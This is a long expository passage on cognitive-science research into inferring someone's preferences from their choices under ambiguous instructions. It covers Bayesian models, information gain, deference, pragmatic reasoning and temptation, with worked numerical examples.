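The researchers sorted the same cards with a model that combined Bayes' rule and the noisy choice rule, without adjusting it to fit the students' answers. They compared the model's order with the students' using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. The students agreed less among themselves about shocks, where "tolerates X" has more than one sensible meaning. Someone who accepts shocks A and X together to avoid a single shock B probably finds both A and X mild, but this choice doesn't show which they mind less.

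Jern and colleagues then checked which parts of Bayes' rule the students' judgments depended on. One simplified model used only the likelihood of the choice if X were the person's favourite. For sweets, its ranking of the cards had a correlation of −0.51 with the students' ranking, so it tended to reverse their order. This is because a noisy chooser is less likely to pick any given item, even a favourite, when there are more alternatives. In the researchers' illustration, someone whose favourite is X takes it 59 percent of the time when there is one alternative and 42 percent when there are two. Under the simplified model, choosing X from three options is therefore weaker evidence of a preference for X than choosing it from two, although it is stronger evidence under the full model and by common sense.

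Another simplified model considered only how surprising the choice was. It did better, with a correlation of 0.74 for sweets, but it gave too much weight to some uninformative choices. If all four bags on offer contain X, a person's choice of one particular bag is fairly surprising but reveals nothing about their preference for X. The students ranked such cards near the bottom. They apparently considered both how well a preference explained the choice and how likely the choice was anyway.

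An older theory holds that people rely instead on rules of thumb, such as that a choice is more revealing if the chosen option has something the others lack. Jern and colleagues turned this theory into ten measurable features, such as the number of items the person passed up, and fitted a weight to each. They then tested the features and inverse decision-making on cards held back from the fitting. The average correlations for sweets were 0.77 for the features and 0.98 for inverse decision-making. For shocks they were 0.69 and 0.90, but a fitting method that guards better against overfitting raised the features' correlation to 0.88.

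The averages also hide differences between people. For 21 of the 39 students in the shock group, a single feature was enough to match the Bayesian model, though the feature varied between students. Many of these students may therefore have been using a shortcut. A group's average answer can follow Bayes' rule closely even if many of its members are doing something simpler.

Rules of thumb are hard to apply when they conflict. In a second experiment, 160 people were divided among eight comparisons, one of which set two rules against each other. Lee chose a bag containing X and one other sweet over two bags of two sweets each. Rachel chose a bag containing only X over two bags of one sweet each. Rachel had fewer other reasons to choose her bag, which suggests that she likes X more, but Lee gave up more sweets to get his, which suggests that he does. The old theory has no rule for weighing these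 two considerations.

Under the Bayesian model, Rachel is slightly more likely than Lee to be the one who likes X more, and participants also slightly favoured her. If X is Rachel's favourite, neither of the other bags can beat hers. Lee might like X just as much and still choose another bag, because he could prefer two sweets he quite likes to X and a sweet he dislikes. His choice is therefore less closely tied to how much he likes X.

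In a third experiment, Jern and colleagues found that participants did not expect people to always choose what they liked best. This fits the assumption of a noisy partner but doesn't establish the exact form of the noise. For sweets, two other choice rules predicted the students' order about as well as the one used here, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.96.

### Recognising that the words left a choice

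All these participants could see the alternatives. After an ordinary conversation, an observer may first have to realise that the words were ambiguous. One clue is that two people understood the same words differently.

*Children use disagreement to infer what happened* (Amemiya, Heyman and Gerstenberg, 2024) studied this inference in children aged 7 to 11. In one story, Sam says something to Robin, and Robin then paints Sam's wagon orange. Two adults overheard Sam, and in some versions they agree that Sam wanted the wagon painted, while in others they disagree. The children in the study have to work out whether Sam asked directly, remarked that the wagon "would look better in a new color", or said only that it had four wheels.

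In the first experiment, 52 children chose the ambiguous remark more often overall when the story included disagreement, but the effect was clear only among the 10- and 11-year-olds. In the second, with 110 children, the researchers dropped the remark about wheels and told each story both with agreement and with disagreement. Under these easier conditions, even the 7-year-olds distinguished the two cases, though older children still did so more reliably.

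About half the children in the second experiment did the opposite task, hearing what Sam said and predicting whether two listeners would agree about it. They expected disagreement 57 percent of the time after an ambiguous remark and 23 percent after a clear request, and the youngest did as well as the oldest. So 7-year-olds already understood that listeners can disagree about ambiguous words, and children improved with age at using this knowledge to reason backwards. Amemiya and colleagues suggest that older children are better at choosing the answer they believe more likely. Their comparison of models rests on only ten averages, too few for a statistical test.

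Agreement between listeners is a weaker clue to whether an instruction was clear than disagreement is. Amemiya and colleagues give an example in which two listeners agree 80 percent of the time about a clear request and half the time about an ambiguous one. If both kinds of remark are equally common, disagreement raises the probability of ambiguity from 0.5 to 0.71, while agreement lowers it only to 0.38. Because listeners who are guessing will often guess alike, an observer who sees two listeners respond in the same way can't be sure that the instruction was clear. Even children who correctly identify a remark as ambiguous have learned only about the remark, and would still need to work out what either listener preferred.

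### Choosers who follow a script

The choosers in these experiments had no real preferences. Jern and colleagues asked about hypothetical people, the preschoolers watched a puppet, and the listeners in the reference game were computer simulations. The experiments therefore test how observers reason, but not whether a real partner's response to an ambiguous instruction reveals what that partner prefers.

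The participants in the 2023 experiment also had an easier task than someone watching a real partner, because they knew from the instructions that the listener always acted on her preference. A real partner might choose red over green one day and green the next, and the observer would have to decide whether this was carelessness, boredom or a change of mind.

Experiments with human listeners usually use the ordinary reference game, as in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*. If a listener in that game picks the blue circle, her choice mainly reflects what she thinks the speaker meant, and any preference for circles would show only as a slight bias.

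To test this directly, researchers would need to measure people's tastes separately, for example by letting them choose freely, before giving them ambiguous instructions and asking observers to guess those tastes from their responses. The observers' success would depend on how strongly real preferences affect such responses, a strength that the simulations fix in advance. Achimova and colleagues also leave open whether their findings about repeated exchanges apply to more natural interactions.

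## Choosing an instruction that will reveal a preference

In the experiments described so far, participants judged a choice made in response to someone else's instruction. An observer who gives the instruction can also decide what to leave unspecified. Some vague instructions reveal more about the agent's preferences than others, so it helps to compare them before giving one.

### Measuring what an instruction is worth

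Entropy is a measure of how uncertain the observer is. If the observer gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *P(h)*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_h P(h)\log_2 P(h)$$

One bit of entropy is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. Entropy is zero when the observer is sure of one hypothesis, and highest when all are equally likely. If the observer gives clouds, circles and squares a probability of 1/3 each, the entropy is log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits.

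The information gain from a response is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. Before giving the instruction, the observer doesn't know which response will come, so they average over the possible ones:

$$G(u) = H_{\text{before}} - \sum_{a} P(a \mid u)\,H_{\text{after}}(a, u)$$

Here *P(a | u)* is the observer's probability that the partner will take option *a* after instruction *u*, and *H*<sub>after</sub>(*a*, *u*) is the entropy of the posterior if the partner does. *G(u)* is the expected information gain.

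The table below applies this to the red cloud, red circle and blue square, using the posteriors already calculated for a partner whose favourite shape has a weight of 0.8.

| Instruction | Permitted options | Average entropy afterwards | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" | 1 | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| "Red" | 2 | 1.25 bits | 0.33 bits |
| "Take any" | 3 | 0.92 bits | 0.66 bits |

If the partner almost always took its favourite available shape, "red" would yield 0.67 bits and "take any" the full 1.58.

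These figures are averages. Although the expected gain is never below zero, a single response can leave the observer less certain than before. Suppose the observer is fairly sure that the partner likes circles best, and assigns a probability of 0.8 to circles and 0.1 to each of the other shapes, for an entropy of 0.92 bits. If the partner takes the cloud after "red", clouds and circles both end up at 0.39 and the entropy rises to 1.54 bits. The observer has still learned that their confidence in circles was too high. If the partner had taken the circle, the entropy would have fallen to 0.45 bits. The observer gave the cloud only a 23 percent chance of being chosen, so the expected gain was 0.22 bits.

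Despite the results in the table, a more specific instruction is sometimes better than the vaguest one. Suppose the observer already knows that squares are not the partner's favourite and thinks clouds and circles are equally likely. "Red" now yields 0.50 bits and "take any" only 0.45, because a tenth of the time the partner will take the square, and the observer then learns nothing about clouds and circles.

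The best instruction also changes as the observer learns. Suppose a cloud, a circle and a square are all red, and the partner always picks the shape it likes most among those the instruction allows. The six possible rankings of the shapes are equally likely, so the observer starts with 2.58 bits of entropy. Saying "red" reveals the favourite and removes 1.58 bits. Saying "red" again reveals nothing more, because the partner will pick the same shape. To get the last bit, the observer needs an instruction that excludes the favourite and allows the other two.

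### A speaker who wants to learn

Achimova, Scontras and others (2022) changed the speaker's goal in the basic RSA model from pointing out an object to learning about the listener. Their speaker predicts how the listener might respond to each word and works out how much the response would be expected to change the speaker's knowledge of the listener. A parameter scales how important information gain is to a given person.

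A simple rule of this kind has the same form as the noisy choice rule:

$$P(u) \propto e^{\lambda G(u)}$$

When the weight *λ* is zero, the speaker ignores information gain and is equally likely to choose any instruction. The speaker favours informative instructions when *λ* is positive and uninformative ones when it is negative. With the three instructions in the table and a *λ* of 5, the speaker says "take any" 82 percent of the time, "red" 16 percent and "blue" 3 percent. With a *λ* of −5, the figures for "take any" and "blue" are swapped.

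The parameter describes people's behaviour but doesn't explain it. Someone with a negative *λ* may dislike ambiguity, speak clearly out of habit, or not have realised that they would learn nothing by using a clear word.

### How many people choose informative words

In the 2022 study, participants saw three objects and helped a speaker choose a word that would reveal something about the listener's preferences. In one scene, "green", "striped" and "cloud" each left the listener a choice of objects, while "blue", "solid" and "circle" did not. Achimova and colleagues report that about 26 percent of participants chose ambiguous words strategically. Others systematically chose unambiguous words, even though their task was to learn about the listener.

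A hundred people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, completed the 2023 paper's second experiment. The researchers excluded two non-native speakers and three people who said they had been confused, which left 95. As in the first experiment, each participant had four trials with each of four simulated listeners, but this time participants chose the word in every trial, then watched the listener's response and set the sliders.

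Participants could have picked ambiguous words by chance, since every scene offered at least one. The researchers therefore calculated how many ambiguous words each participant would have picked at random and subtracted this from the number they actually picked. The result was above zero for 84 percent of participants and above five for 55 percent.

The second figure is the better evidence of strategy. If everyone had picked at random, about half would still have scored above zero, but fewer than one in a hundred would have beaten chance by more than five words out of 16.

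The researchers measured strategic choice differently in the two studies, so the difference between 26 and 55 percent may not reflect a real increase. In 2022 they fitted their model to each person's choices and counted people as strategic if the weight on information gain was high enough. In 2023 they counted ambiguous words instead. Achimova and colleagues acknowledge that both cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. They still think the newer design probably encouraged strategic choices, because participants who saw how a listener responded to one word could better anticipate which words would be useful next. This is plausible, but a proper test would apply one measure to two groups, only one of which saw the responses.

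### Whether better words lead to better inferences

The researchers gave each word a quality score, based on how many values of the relevant feature it let the listener choose between. For shape, a word that fitted a circle and a square scored two, one that also fitted a cloud scored three, and an unambiguous word scored one. They then rescaled the scores to a range of 0 to 1, where 1 meant that no other word in the scene could have revealed more.

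Participants who chose better words learned more about the listeners. Average word quality explained 46 percent of the variance in how many pairs of feature values participants put in the right order. Part of this connection is inevitable, since someone who always says "blue" when there is one blue object has no evidence to learn from. Attentive participants may also have been better at both parts of the task. The score is also limited because it judges each trial separately. If a participant used a three-way choice to find the favourite and then offered the same choice again, both words would score 1, although the second would reveal nothing new.

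The researchers also compared the results with those of the first experiment, in which participants did not choose the words. They sorted the new experiment's four-trial blocks by whether the words the participant chose had yielded enough evidence for a full ranking or only a partial one.

| Result at the end of a block | Words fixed in advance | Words chosen by the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Named the favourite, full-ranking evidence | 0.50 | 0.72 |
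| Named the favourite, partial-ranking evidence | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Pairs in the right order out of three, full-ranking evidence | 1.94 | 2.15 |

Choosing the words seems to have helped participants where the task was hardest. When the evidence was sufficient, almost 60 percent of them worked out the full ranking, and it made little difference which piece of evidence came last. Achimova and colleagues suggest that taking part in every step of the reasoning made participants more engaged and helped them understand it better.

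Other explanations are possible. The first experiment recruited people through Prolific and the second through Mechanical Turk, so the two groups may have differed from the start. In the second experiment, a full-ranking block also occurred only when a participant chose words good enough to create it, so people who understood the task well would have contributed more of these blocks. In the first experiment, everyone completed the same kinds of blocks. A fairer comparison would pair each active participant with a second person who sees the same words and responses but doesn't choose anything.

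### Words that avoid commitment

Outside the laboratory, people are often vague to avoid an argument. Achimova, Franke and Butz (2025), in *The alignment model of indirect communication*, give the example of someone who is thrilled by an election result but calls it "interesting" rather than "amazing", in case the listener feels the opposite.

Their model extends the RSA framework to this situation. It represents an opinion as a probability distribution over a scale from negative to positive. The centre of the distribution is the person's position, and its narrowness reflects how firmly they hold it. The speaker weighs two goals when choosing a word:

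$$U(u) = \gamma\,U_{\text{inf}}(u) + (1-\gamma)\,U_{\text{soc}}(u)$$

The informational utility, *U*<sub>inf</sub>, is higher the closer the word's usual meaning is to the speaker's own opinion. The social utility, *U*<sub>soc</sub>, is higher the closer that meaning is to the listener's opinion, averaged over the opinions the speaker thinks the listener might hold. The weight *γ* runs from 0 (only agreement matters) to 1 (only honesty matters). When a speaker expects disagreement and cares about both goals, the best word is often one whose meaning lies between the two opinions.

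To find out what the words usually mean, the researchers first asked 51 people to rate ten of them, from "terrible" to "amazing", on a scale of one to five hearts. They then asked 98 people to choose words for a speaker with a strongly positive or strongly negative opinion, and analysed the answers of 91. The speaker wanted to share this opinion, avoid conflict, or do both. The listener either agreed completely or held the opposite view.

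When the goal included avoiding conflict, participants chose indirect words (neutral, or milder than the speaker's real opinion) more often for speakers who disagreed with the listener than for those who agreed. For speakers who disagreed, they also chose indirect words more often when the goal was to share an opinion and avoid conflict than when it was only to share an opinion. These differences were in the predicted direction, but their 95 percent credible intervals only just excluded zero. Contrary to another prediction, participants were not reliably more indirect when avoiding conflict was the only goal. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to stop being informative altogether.

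Participants in this experiment knew the listener's opinion in every trial, so the results support the claim that people soften their words when they know someone disagrees with them. The experiment didn't directly test what people do when they are unsure whether the listener agrees, although the model covers that case too.

The third experiment is more relevant to an observer's problem because it asked people to interpret a reply. The researchers recruited 286 people and analysed the answers of 274. Participants read short exchanges between two people who wanted to share their opinions without conflict, then judged what the second speaker really thought. They tended to infer a less positive opinion from the same reply when the first speaker's remark was more positive.

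The model predicts this pattern. The table shows the probability it gives to each opinion the second speaker might really hold when that speaker calls the election results "decent". In this simulation *γ* is 0.8, and all five opinions start out equally likely.

| First speaker's word | Strongly negative | Slightly negative | Neutral | Slightly positive | Strongly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
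| "Terrible" | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| "Okay" | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| "Amazing" | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

The same reply also gives a different amount of information depending on what the first speaker said. The entropy over five equally likely opinions is 2.32 bits. If the second speaker says "decent" after the first says "terrible", the entropy falls to about 1.79 bits. After "amazing", it falls only to about 2.04 bits, because the second speaker may just be going along with the first. Similarly, an observer who has let slip that they like clouds should learn less from a partner who takes the cloud than from one who takes the circle.

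Achimova and colleagues model speakers who are indirect to avoid conflict, rather than speakers who choose words for what the reply is likely to reveal. Any insight into the listener is a by-product, so an observer who is willing to wait can learn from ordinary vague remarks without planning them as tests.

### A vague instruction or a direct question

An observer who wants to know which shape the partner likes best could ask directly. If the partner always answered truthfully, the question would yield all 1.58 bits, more than twice what "take any" yields from a partner with a weight of 0.8.

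Answers are not always that reliable. Suppose the partner sometimes names one of the other two shapes at random instead of its real favourite. By the same formula, an answer that is right 90 percent of the time yields 1.02 bits. At 80 percent it yields 0.66 bits, exactly as much as "take any", and at two-thirds it yields 0.33, about as much as "red". The comparison therefore depends on whether the partner's words or its actions follow its preferences more closely.

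Few people have a reason to lie about shapes, but on sensitive subjects the pull towards agreement that the 2025 model describes can distort an answer, particularly if the partner knows what the observer would like to hear. The partner may also refuse to discuss the subject. Achimova and colleagues cite a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which almost half of American adults had stopped discussing politics with someone. Many people have also never thought about the question. For example, someone who has no idea how thick they like their bread may still cut it to the same thickness every time.

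The partner is also less likely to notice a vague instruction than a question, which makes it harder to tailor the response. This advantage disappears if the partner realises that the observer keeps asking for "a red one" when there are two on the table. The partner may then choose whatever gives a good impression, and the choice becomes evidence of what impression the partner wants to make. The simulated listeners in the experiments could not become suspicious, so the results don't show how quickly a real partner would. The test also involves some concealment, and the partner may stop trusting the observer after discovering it.

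The main drawback of a vague instruction is that the observer may not get what they wanted. Brochhagen gives an example to show why unsure speakers avoid ambiguity. A listener's expectations favour one of two meanings by 0.9 to 0.1. A speaker who knows which meaning the listener favours can convey it with a short ambiguous message, but if the speaker thinks the listener is equally likely to favour either one, the short message will fail half the time.

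An ambiguous instruction is more worthwhile when the two will deal with each other again, because a mistake does harm once, while the observer can use what they learn many times. Suppose the observer wants the red cloud but says only "red", and that getting a circle would be as bad as one wrong guess about the partner's favourite shape later on. The partner will take the circle half the time, so the expected loss is 0.5. The observer's chance of guessing the favourite rises from 0.33 to 0.59, a gain of 0.26 for each later guess. The ambiguous instruction is therefore worthwhile if the observer will need to guess at least twice.

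A question has costs as well. It takes time, it interrupts the partner, and it may seem intrusive. If *v* is what a bit of information is worth to the observer, *r* is the expected loss from an unwanted result, and *c* is the cost of asking, the vague instruction is the better choice when

$$v\,G_{\text{vague}} - r > v\,G_{\text{question}} - c$$

A question that the partner answers correctly 90 percent of the time yields 0.35 bits more information than the vague instruction "take any". The vague instruction is therefore better only if the drawbacks of asking outweigh the risk of an unwanted result by at least the value of those 0.35 bits. If neither side of the inequality is above zero, the observer should give a clear instruction and do without the information.

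Nobody can put exact figures on *v*, *r* and *c*, but comparing them still gives a usable rule. The observer should leave the gap open when any permitted result would do, when similar choices will come up again, and when the partner's answer to a question would be unreliable or awkward to get. "Slice the loaf" meets the first two conditions in most households. The observer should ask when a wrong result would be expensive or hard to undo, or when there is only one chance to learn. "Book me a flight" is a bad way to find out whether an assistant prefers early departures, especially if the ticket is non-refundable.

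The partner may ask "Which one?" instead of choosing. If the observer names an object, they get the one they wanted but lose the evidence of the partner's preference, because the partner no longer has a choice to make. An observer who would be happy with either object can leave the choice open by answering "Whichever you like", though this also tells the partner that the choice is a matter of taste.

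## Separating a preference from other reasons for a choice

A well-chosen instruction lets a partner show a preference, but the partner's choice may have other causes. Achimova and colleagues write of their task that "we cannot specifically test whether it is the preferences or other factors" that determine which object the listener takes. This hardly matters in their experiments, because they program the listener, but it matters with a real partner, who might take the red cloud for any of the reasons in the table. Each test changes something that should make no difference to a partner who just likes clouds.

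| Why the partner might take the cloud | What the observer can change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Deference: it thinks the observer wants the cloud | Let the partner keep what it takes | It takes the circle |
| Pragmatic reasoning: "red" seems to mean the cloud | Say that any red object will do | It takes either object |
| False or missing belief: it hasn't noticed the circle | Point out both objects | It starts taking the circle |
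| Inconsistency over time: the cloud tempts it only at the moment of choice | Ask today for tomorrow's choice | It picks the circle for tomorrow |
| Effort: the cloud is nearer | Put the circle nearer | It takes the circle |
| Salience or position: the cloud stands out or is in the middle | Rearrange the objects | It takes whatever is in the middle |
| Habit: it always takes the cloud | Change the routine | It gives up the cloud without trying to get it back |

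### Deference

Deference is the most serious of these problems because a cooperative partner should defer. Someone who asks for "a red one" usually hopes the partner will consider which red one the asker would like. A partner's choices therefore reveal less about its own taste as it gets better at helping.

In the earlier example, a red cloud, a red circle and a blue square were on the table, and the partner took the cloud after hearing "red". With a weight of 0.8 for the favourite shape, this raised the probability that the partner prefers clouds from 1/3 to 0.593. Now suppose that the partner defers half the time. It knows that the observer likes clouds, so when it defers it takes the cloud with probability 0.9. Its overall probability of taking the cloud is then:

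- 0.5 × 0.889 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.894 if the partner prefers clouds
- 0.5 × 0.111 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.506 if the partner prefers circles
- 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7 if the partner prefers squares

Bayes' rule gives these posteriors:

| What the observer assumes and sees | Clouds | Circles | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner never defers and takes the cloud | 0.593 | 0.074 | 0.333 |
| The partner defers half the time and takes the cloud | 0.426 | 0.241 | 0.333 |
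| The partner defers half the time and takes the circle | 0.117 | 0.549 | 0.333 |

When the partner takes the cloud, that choice used to favour a preference for clouds over one for circles by eight to one, and now favours it by less than two to one. Taking the circle still favours a preference for circles by almost five to one. The cloud loses more weight as evidence because deference explains it well and explains the circle badly. The observer should raise the probability that the partner was deferring from 0.5 to 0.64 after seeing the cloud taken, but lower it from 0.5 to 0.17 after seeing the circle taken, so the circle was probably the partner's own choice. The cloud reduces the observer's uncertainty by only 0.04 bits, and the circle reduces it by 0.22 bits.

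The observer has to be right about what the partner believes, though. If the partner thinks the observer likes circles, and the observer doesn't know this, the partner may take the circle to please the observer, who will then mistake the choice for strong evidence that the partner itself likes circles.

Repetition helps less than one might expect. If the partner decides afresh each time whether to defer, ten clouds in a row raise the probability that it prefers clouds to 0.92. If instead the partner either always defers or never does, and the observer thinks both equally likely, ten clouds raise the probability only to 0.48. Further clouds don't help, because they increasingly suggest that the partner always defers.

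Hiding the observer's own taste also helps little unless the partner then follows its own. A deferring partner who doesn't know what the observer likes may instead guess at random, and either choice then raises the probability of a preference for the chosen shape to 0.46. The expected information gain is 0.07 bits, slightly less than the 0.09 bits when the partner knows that the observer likes clouds, because the observer can no longer tell when a choice goes against their taste.

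A better test uses two speakers, one known to like clouds and one known to like circles. Suppose that the partner takes the cloud 85 percent of the time for the cloud-lover and 45 percent of the time for the circle-lover. If a deferring partner follows the speaker's taste 90 percent of the time, always deferring would produce an 80-point gap (90 percent versus 10 percent). The actual gap is 40 points, so the partner defers half the time. To reach 85 percent with the cloud-lover, it must take the cloud 80 percent of the time when it doesn't defer.

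The average of the two rates is 65 percent, which suggests that the partner itself prefers clouds. Deference makes the partner choose clouds more often with one speaker and circles more often with the other, so its effects cancel out in the average, and any average above 50 percent reflects the partner's own preference. The observer doesn't need to know how closely a deferring partner follows the speaker's taste, but must assume that the partner is equally keen to please both speakers. The method also fails if the partner always defers, because its choices then don't depend on its own preference.

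Letting the partner keep the object is simpler, but the choice may still reflect consideration for other people. *Testing the social mindfulness paradigm* describes a task that measures such consideration. A participant picks one of three objects, such as two blue pens and a green one, knowing that a second person will choose from what remains. Taking the green pen leaves the second person with no choice of colour, so researchers score taking a blue one as considerate. But someone who takes a blue pen may just like blue, and someone who picks at random will take a blue pen two thirds of the time. The version in *Social Mindfulness and Psychosis* therefore adds control trials with two objects of each kind, so the second person can still choose either kind whatever the participant takes. A participant who also takes blue pens in the control trials probably likes blue.

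A choice made in an unclear situation may reflect concern for reputation rather than a preference. In *A new perspective on culture-specific behavior*, Bownds (2008) describes a study in which students could take one of five pens as a reward for filling in a survey. Students at Hokkaido in Japan were less likely than students at Michigan to take a pen that was the only one of its colour. In *Preferences Versus Strategies as Explanations for Culture-Specific Behavior*, Yamagishi and colleagues (2008) argue that the Japanese students were following a default strategy of avoiding anything that might damage their reputation when a situation was unclear, rather than showing a preference for conformity. When the researchers made it clear whether a choice could attract a negative evaluation, the cultural difference disappeared. An observer can apply the same test by making clear to the partner whether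 anyone will judge the choice.

### Reasoning about what the words meant

A partner can also set its own taste aside because the wording seems to pick out one object. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, by Duff, Mayn and Demberg, gives the example of a bakery that sells a plain apple pie, an apple pie with a crumb topping and a Black Forest cake. A customer who orders "apple pie" will probably get the plain one, because someone who wanted the topping would have mentioned it. The baker's choice is therefore not evidence of which pie the baker likes.

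Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, measured how often people reason like this. Participants saw a message such as "red hat" and three figures, for example a robot in a red hat, a green monster in a red hat and a purple monster. They knew the speaker could name only the two colours of hat and the two kinds of monster, so no message meant "robot". A speaker who meant the green monster could have sent "green monster", which makes "red hat" more likely to mean the robot. The 51 participants in the analysis chose the robot, or its equivalent in other scenes, 77 percent of the time.

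Participants in that experiment didn't need to like robots to produce the result. But an observer who ignored pragmatic reasoning would expect almost the same result from someone with a preference weight of 0.8 for robots and 0.2 for monsters.

The experiment also had harder scenes, in which the speaker could have used a second message for either figure. For example, "green monster" might fit two monsters, one in a red hat and one in a blue hat, while a robot also wears a red hat. "Blue hat" would have identified its wearer, but "red hat" would not, so "green monster" probably means the monster in the red hat. Participants chose that figure only 57 percent of the time, not far above guessing.

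These averages hide large differences between people. Franke and Degen fitted a model with three types of listener and estimated that about 30 percent of people take the words literally and guess between the objects that fit. About 56 percent consider which other true messages the speaker could have sent, which is enough for the easy scenes. Only 14 percent assume that the speaker picked the most informative message, as the standard RSA listener does. A model that treats everyone as this last type still had a correlation of 0.997 with the group's average choices across the experiments on listeners and speakers.

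The proportions also vary between studies. When Mayn and Demberg repeated the experiment with 254 people and plain coloured shapes, about 34 percent were in the most literal group, 26 percent in the middle group and 40 percent in the most sophisticated group. An observer who wants to correct for pragmatic reasoning therefore can't simply use either set of figures.

The same partner may also read an instruction differently at different times. Duff and colleagues propose that people begin with simple strategies and put in more effort only when experience gives them a reason to. In their experiment, 149 people played 36 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen correctly. Success in the easy scenes rose from 62.9 percent in the first quarter of the experiment to 73.7 percent in the last. People who spent longer on unsolvable anagrams, relative to easy ones, also made more pragmatic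 choices, which suggests that persistence matters. There was weaker evidence that sensitivity to negative feedback matters, as the estimate was compatible with no effect. An observer who saw only the choices might mistake the participants' improvement at the game for a growing preference for certain shapes.

One way to detect pragmatic reasoning is to keep the objects and the word the same and change the speaker. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* reports two experiments that did this. Participants divided 100 points between three objects according to how likely the speaker was to mean each one. They gave the pragmatic answer an average of 70.8 points when they thought the message came from an adult, and 57.3 when they thought it came from a four-year-old. In the cover story, the children were writing to an alien, which may have affected the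 result, so the second experiment left the alien out. The gap shrank to 70.7 against 62.2.

A preference for red squares shouldn't depend on who says "red", so if the partner chooses differently depending on the speaker, that suggests it is reasoning about the speaker. That reasoning may not be about words, because the partner might also try harder to please an adult than a child, or vice versa. Two more direct tests are to tell the partner that any red object will do and to make an equally clear word available for each object.

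The observer can also ask the partner to explain the choice. The same researchers did this at the end of their experiments and sorted the answers by type. Some participants described the speaker's alternatives, and many said they had guessed. Only one person in each experiment mentioned that a colour was popular or striking. Such answers are useful clues, but the researchers caution that people may reason about a speaker without realising or reporting it.

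### False beliefs and temptation

A choice can have other explanations besides preference even when the partner is alone and nobody has asked for anything. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats every departure from a person's preferences as random noise will predict this person's behaviour well but wrongly infer that they value smoking.

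Evans and colleagues keep the noisy choice rule but add two systematic causes of error. The first is false belief. Their simulated agent works out the expected utility of each action from what it believes, not from what is true, and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule as it looks around. The second is hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give future rewards less weight according to the formula

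$$\text{present value} = \frac{U}{1 + kd}$$

where *U* is the reward, *d* is the delay and *k* is how strongly the agent discounts. If *k* is 1 and the delay is in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the agent takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, it changes its mind and takes the $100.

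The agents in their examples walk around a grid looking for lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut store just before she gets there. Suppose donuts give her 6 units of utility on arrival, while the cafe gives her 2 on arrival and 8 one step later. If *k* is 1 and she is six steps from the donuts and eight from the cafe, donuts are worth 6/7, or 0.86, and the cafe is worth 2/9 + 8/10, or 1.02, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of the donut store, donuts are worth 6 and the cafe, now two steps away, is worth 2.67.

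Alice is what economists call a naive agent, because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her own weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut store and reaches the cafe.

An observer sees only the agent's routes, so Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule to jointly infer its utilities, its beliefs, how noisy its choices are, whether and how strongly it discounts, and whether it is naive or sophisticated about its discounting.

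Alice's route suggests that she set out for the cafe because she likes it more than donuts, but not so much more that she could resist them on the way. However, another branch of the donut store is slightly closer to where she started. If the observer doesn't know what she knew, she may have wanted donuts all along and either never heard of the nearer branch or liked the farther one better. Beth's detour to the cafe takes her past a closed noodle shop. Either she was avoiding the temptation of donuts, or she wanted noodles and settled for the cafe when she found the shop closed.

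The researchers asked people to explain the same routes. In one experiment, 120 participants knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had seen it go to the cafe twice before. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In another experiment, 71 participants did not have this background and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and simple preferences scored higher than temptation, both in these participants' answers and in the model. This is reasonable because temptation explains the routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

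A third experiment tested whether people would infer a preference for the option an agent chose less often. Fifty participants saw an agent go to the donut store twice and to the cafe once, taking Beth's detour. Under a model without temptation, the agent prefers donuts. The full model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the cafe, and 54 percent of participants also judged that it did.

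That majority is small, and an even split is within the reported 7-point margin of error. The experiment shows that many people don't simply count choices, but it doesn't show that they are confident in the alternative. People's judgments are also an imperfect standard of accuracy, since participants and the model could be wrong about the agent in the same way. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for future work.

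Observing more of the same behaviour may not settle these questions, since behaviour alone cannot separate planning errors from preferences. Changing the situation can often help more. If Beth learns that the noodle shop is closed and then walks directly to the cafe, she had probably been hoping for noodles. If she still takes the detour, it was probably because of the donuts. The observer could also ask Alice to order lunch the evening before. If she orders from the cafe in the evening but buys donuts whenever she walks past them, her choices depend on timing.

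The observer then has to decide which choice reflects Alice's preference. Evans and colleagues use her undiscounted utilities, which match the evening order. This is an assumption, though it seems right for the smoker who wants to quit. A person may plan a healthy lunch in the evening because planning it requires no sacrifice, and some people would say that Alice really prefers donuts.

### Effort, position and habit

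Effort is easier to deal with because the observer can often measure it. The noisy choice rule subtracts it from an option's utility. If the partner takes a nearby cloud, it may like clouds or may not want to walk. The observer can move the cloud farther away, a step at a time, until the partner takes the cloud and the circle equally often. How much farther away the cloud is than the circle then shows how much more the partner likes clouds. If the partner switches to the circle as soon as the cloud is one step farther away than the circle, it has little preference for clouds. As with deference, a choice is stronger evidence of a preference when the partner had some other reason to choose differently.

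Thinking also takes effort. Participants in the experiment by Duff and colleagues typically took 1.71 seconds to answer correctly when the message was clear, 3.13 seconds in the easy ambiguous scenes, and 3.67 seconds in the hard ones. A hurried partner may take the first object that fits, so it helps to allow plenty of time.

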